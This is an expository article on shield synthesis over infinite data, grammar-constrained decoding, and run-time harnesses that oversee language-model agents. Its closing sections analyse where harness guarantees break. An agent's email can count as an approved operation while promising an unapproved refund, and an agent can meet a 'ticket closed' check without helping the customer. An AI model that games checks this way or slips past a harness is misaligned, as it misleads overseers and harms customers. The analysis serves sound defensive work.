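Temporal logic modulo theories replaces yes-or-no propositions, such as "the gate is open", with constraints on data, such as *x* < 2. A theory, such as integer arithmetic, defines the symbols. In *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023) turn such specifications into ordinary finite games.

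In one of their examples, the environment picks an integer *x* at each step and the system answers with an integer *y*. There are two rules:

- If *x* < 2, then *y* must be greater than 1 at the next step.
- If *x* ≥ 2, then *y* must be less than *x* at the same step.

Each player has infinitely many moves, but the rules depend only on whether *x* < 2, *y* > 1 and *y* < *x* are true. The method replaces each constraint with a yes-or-no variable. It then uses a solver to find which combinations of answers the system can produce for each *x*, and groups the values of *x* that leave the same options:

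| Environment's move | What the system can make true |
|---|---|
| *x* < 2 | *y* > 1, or *y* < *x*, or neither |
| *x* = 2 | exactly one of *y* > 1 and *y* < *x* |
| *x* > 2 | *y* > 1, or *y* < *x*, or both |

The environment now has three moves and the system has a few answers to each, so standard tools can solve the game. The 2023 paper merges the last two rows, which doesn't change who wins, because an environment playing to win would choose *x* = 2. Over the integers, the environment wins by playing 1 and then 2, since no integer lies strictly between 1 and 2. Over the real numbers, the system wins by always answering 1.5.

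Three constraints give 2³ = 8 combinations and 2⁸ = 256 conceivable groups. The number of groups grows doubly exponentially with the number of constraints, so Rodríguez and Sánchez use a solver to skip most of them.

They prove that it is decidable whether a winning strategy exists, provided the solver can decide questions of the form "is there an *x* such that for all *y* …". The solver can decide these for linear arithmetic over the integers and for real arithmetic, even with multiplication. The result covers liveness as well as safety because the method leaves the temporal operators unchanged.

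The restriction is that a constraint can't compare values from different steps. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2022) explains that without such comparisons, the constraints at one step are unrelated to those at the next, so propositions can replace them. The robot's countdown falls outside this class because "one less than at the previous step" compares values from different steps.

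*First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (Winkler, 2025) allows these comparisons for tasks that end after finitely many steps. This makes the problem undecidable, even over the integers with only comparisons between variables and constants. Winkler's procedure works backwards, computing formulas that describe when the agent can win. Any strategy it returns is correct, but it may run forever. It is guaranteed to find a strategy only if one of bounded length exists, so the guarantee doesn't cover the robot whose gate operator can announce any number.

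### Shields over infinite data

Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build two kinds of post-shield from this abstraction.

The more permissive shield computes the winning region of the finite game and accepts any number that keeps play inside it. Suppose *y* must exceed 9 after any step with *x* < 10, and *y* must be at most *x* whenever *x* ≥ 10. If the environment sets *x* to 5 and then 10, and the policy responds to the 10 with *y* = 11, the shield replaces the 11 with 10, the only integer that satisfies both rules. This shield's correctness theorem covers only safety specifications. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues note that computing a winning region may not terminate, especially for liveness.

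The other shield computes a single winning controller and requires the policy's number to satisfy the same constraints as the controller's choice. Its theorem covers progress as well as safety, so if the controller visits the Dock infinitely often, the shielded policy does too, but only because the controller determines when to go. The policy can choose only details that don't affect which constraints hold, such as a speed within a permitted range. If every action were yes-or-no, the policy would have no choice, and the designer could run the controller instead.

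The paper focuses on safety, and its comparison on 13 specifications measures only computing time. Its shields took 0.16 milliseconds on average to produce an output, compared with 0.56 for an earlier method, so they are fast enough for many robots. The results don't show whether a shielded policy makes progress.

### Explaining why no shield exists

When the environment can force a violation, the designer needs to know how. A complete winning strategy for the environment may be too large to understand, so Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues look for short ones in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025). They write out the specification for *k* steps and use a solver to check whether the environment has moves that violate it however the system responds. If not, they increase *k*.

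The simplest explanation is a fixed list of moves, such as "1, then 2" in the integer game. Sometimes the environment's moves have to depend on the system's answers. Suppose the system must answer above 9 next if its answer to the first move is negative, and 9 or below otherwise. The environment can then follow a negative answer with a move that requires a number below 10, and any other answer with a move that requires a number above 18. No integer meets both requirements in either case.

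A search for fixed lists can miss a failure. A search that allows reactions finds one for every safety specification that has no shield, if *k* is large enough, but it takes much longer. On eight benchmarks in two versions each, searching for a fixed list over 100 steps took 8 to 14 seconds with the faster method, after a few seconds of preparation. Allowing reactions took 6 to 89 minutes for 10 steps.

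In a drone example, one explanation showed that the specification allowed wind too strong for any manoeuvre. Another relied on wind that reversed direction from one step to the next, which the designer could rule out as unrealistic.

The method works only for safety properties because it relies on a violation occurring within *k* steps. If the gate in front of the Dock can stay closed forever, no finite list of moves shows that the robot has failed. The explanation would have to be a rule the environment can follow forever, such as "keep the gate closed".

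### Language models as masked policies

A language model writes text by choosing one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. The number of possible texts is infinite, but each choice has finitely many options. So by König's lemma, if a mask makes the model finish on every possible run, its output has a maximum length.

Programs often need a language model's output in a strict format. In constrained decoding, a mask removes tokens that would break the format. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the usual rule, which is to remove every token that leaves no valid completion. This is difficult because one token may cover several units of the grammar or only part of one.

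*ChopChop* (2025) calls a text completable if some continuation makes it valid. A mask that keeps every text completable corresponds to a liveness-preserving shield, with a valid finished text as the goal. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the matching guarantee that if the model stops, its output is valid. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that this doesn't guarantee that the model stops or that the program it writes is correct.

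For example, suppose a format has only three tokens: an opening bracket, a closing bracket and an end marker. Every bracket must have a partner. The mask always allows "(", allows ")" if a bracket is open, and allows the end marker if none is. After "(()", the model may write either bracket but may not end.

Suppose the model starts with "(", then chooses "(" with probability 0.6 and ")" with probability 0.4 while a bracket is open, and ends as soon as it can. Let *q* be the chance that it ever closes a given bracket. It either closes the bracket at once or opens another and then has to close both, so

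*q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*²

The smaller solution, *q* = 2/3, is the relevant one. One output in three therefore never ends, even though the mask ensures that every text can still be completed and the probabilities never change. If the model is equally likely to open or close a bracket, it finishes with probability one, but the mean length is infinite. If it closes brackets with probability 0.6, it finishes after 5 more tokens on average.

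The theorem about fair policies doesn't help because the number of open brackets has no limit, so the state space is infinite. Limiting the nesting would make the grammar finite, but a language model's probabilities depend on the whole text so far, so the probability of closing a bracket could still keep shrinking. The probability of *go* shrank in this way for a robot that had a one-half chance of never leaving the Yard.

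A mask also doesn't account for how likely the model is to complete a valid output. In an example from *Attention Meets Reachability*, a model begins with token *b* 40% of the time, but only 1% of its unmasked continuations from *b* are valid. Of the valid outputs it would produce without a mask, only 6.25% begin with *b*. With the mask, the model still begins with *b* 40% of the time, because the mask allows *b* as long as a valid continuation exists. *GrammarRL* (2026) makes the same point and trains the model with the mask in place, rewarding complete outputs, so that the model can learn which admissible tokens lead to useful outputs.

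Replacing tokens after the model has proposed them can cause a livelock. Diffusion models fill in tokens out of order, which makes it harder to check whether a proposal fits the grammar. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) accepts a proposal only after finding a way to fill the gaps before it so that the grammar still allows the text to continue. If the model keeps making proposals that fail this test, decoding almost stalls. The method then returns to a stored text that passed the test and adds one token that the grammar certainly allows. This lets decoding continue but doesn't ensure that the output ends.

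### Token limits as deadlines

In practice, every language model stops at some token limit. If the software cuts the output off there, a model with a limit of 10 tokens can output ten opening brackets. The grammar mask allows each bracket because they could all be closed if there were no limit.

*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) includes the limit in the mask. For each state of the format's automaton, the method computes the fewest tokens needed for a valid ending. With *r* tokens left, it admits a token only if

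1 + (tokens the format then forces) + (fewest tokens needed after that) ≤ *r*

This is the mask with a deadline and a fallback controller, where the fallback is the shortest valid ending. In the bracket example, with a limit of 10 tokens, a model that always gives "(" the highest probability writes five of them. It then has five tokens left and five brackets to close, so the mask allows only ")".

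The paper proves that if a valid output fits within the limit at the start, every output generated under the mask is valid, regardless of the probabilities the model assigns. If none fits, the software can report this before generation begins. The theorem also states that the mask is the least restrictive one possible. This is consistent with the result that no most permissive mask enforces "eventually", because a fixed limit turns the requirement into a safety property. On the formats tested, the mask had no effect until the last 17 to 38 tokens.

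Computing the shortest ending may be impractical for a complicated format. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) instead describes software that always keeps one complete, verified ending in reserve. The model may choose a token that departs from this ending only if the software has verified another ending that follows that token and fits the limit. If the software fails to find one, the model has fewer tokens to choose from, but the output still ends correctly.

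Neither method guarantees that the content is complete. If the mask takes effect when a model has listed 30 of 50 items, the model will close the list correctly but leave out the other 20.

### Agents that propose actions

A language-model agent also acts, for example by running code or changing records. It proposes each operation to software that sits between the model and its tools. *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) calls this software a harness. The harness works as a post-shield because it can accept, rewrite, delay or retry a proposed operation, or use another tool.

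The first of two kinds of guarantee uses the viable set, which contains the states from which the harness can avoid violations forever. This set is the winning region of a safety game in which the harness must have a safe intervention for every proposal the model might make.

The second guarantee uses sets *R*₀, *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on. *R*₀ contains the states in which the harness has verified that the task is done. A viable state joins *R*ₙ₊₁ if, for every proposal the model might make, some intervention leads only to states in *R*ₙ. The harness can therefore force completion within *n* steps from any state in *R*ₙ. If a viable state is outside all these sets, the harness can keep the agent safe but can't guarantee a completion time, so it may have to stall.

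If the harness can't observe the full state, it has to work with belief supports, as a robot with limited sensors does. A model with 20 states can have up to 1,048,575 belief supports, so exact computation is practical only for small models.

The guarantees depend on a list of what the model might propose in each situation. A list that includes too much can be as unhelpful as one that leaves something out. Suppose operation *a* is harmless in state 0 but fatal in state 1, operation *b* is the reverse, and the harness can't change either operation. If the conversation so far ensures that the model proposes only *a* in state 0 and only *b* in state 1, the agent is safe. If the designer ignores the conversation and lists both operations for both states, neither state is viable. Zhong and Zhu prove that ignoring history never enlarges the viable set and can make it empty.

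The assumption matters even more for progress. If the list includes useless proposals, the harness must be able to turn them into useful operations, or the state won't belong to any *R*ₙ. Zhong and Zhu avoid this problem in their experiment by assuming that every proposal completes exactly one remaining part of the task, so the harness only has to carry out the proposals safely.

### Testing a harness

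The experiment used three families of language models and 30 tasks, each requiring 2, 4 or 6 updates to a record. One of two servers was in charge at any time, and sending an update to the other was a violation. The harness could send an update to either server or hold it back. The first attempt at an update could fail silently, but a retry always worked. Repeating a successful update was also a violation. A full harness therefore needed at most two attempts per update.

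Zhong and Zhu compared this harness with three weaker versions, using 450 episodes for each. In 428 of the 450, all the model's proposals met the assumption. The results for those episodes were:

| Harness | Violations | Tasks completed | Completion verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| Can't see which server is in charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can use only one server | 0 | 410 | 410 |
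| Can't check whether an update worked | 0 | 410 | not possible |

All four were equally safe, but the second never got anything done. The only action it had that was safe in both cases was holding back the update, which left it in the same livelock as a robot that waits in the Yard forever. Zhong and Zhu had programmed it to stop at that point, so this result confirms their analysis but doesn't measure how a real agent would behave.

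The last row is hard to reconcile with the others. The full harness needed 85 retries, so failures must have affected at least 22 episodes, even if they were as concentrated as possible. The paired design implies that a harness that never retries faced the same failures, so it should have left at least those 22 tasks incomplete, but the table shows only 18. The theorems don't depend on these figures, but the completion rates are weak evidence about how often the problems occur.

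### What a list of checked operations leaves out

Zhong and Zhu cite other systems that enforce rules on agents at run time, including AgentSpec, which lets users write their own. Temporal logic can express many such rules once software has translated each proposal into an operation from a fixed list. For an agent that handles refunds, two rules might be:

- The agent never issues a refund before a manager approves it.
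- Every customer request eventually gets a response.

The first rule is a safety property. The harness can enforce it by rejecting *refund* until *approve* has occurred, and it can reject any operation it doesn't recognise. But if the model keeps proposing unrecognised operations, a harness that only rejects them will never respond to the customer. To enforce the second rule, the harness needs a deadline and an operation it can carry out by itself, such as passing the request to a human after 20 steps. If that operation always works, this guarantees a handover by the deadline, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent solves the customer's problem.

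A rule about amounts is only slightly harder to check. To ensure that no refund exceeds the approved amount, the harness only has to store that amount. But such rules compare values from different steps, and deciding in advance whether an agent can always satisfy a set of them is, in general, an undecidable problem.

The translation into operations is also less reliable for text than for numbers. Boolean abstraction groups two numbers only if they leave the other player the same options, so the answer for the finite game also holds for the original. But two emails can both count as *send reply* even if one answers the customer's question and the other promises a refund that nobody approved. The harness treats them alike unless another program reads the text, and if that program is a language model, the proof does not cover its errors.

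Zhong and Zhu stress that a successful response from a tool doesn't prove that the call had the intended effect, so the harness must read the record back. This check can verify only what the record contains, so if the goal is a ticket marked "closed", an agent can reach it by closing the ticket without helping the customer.
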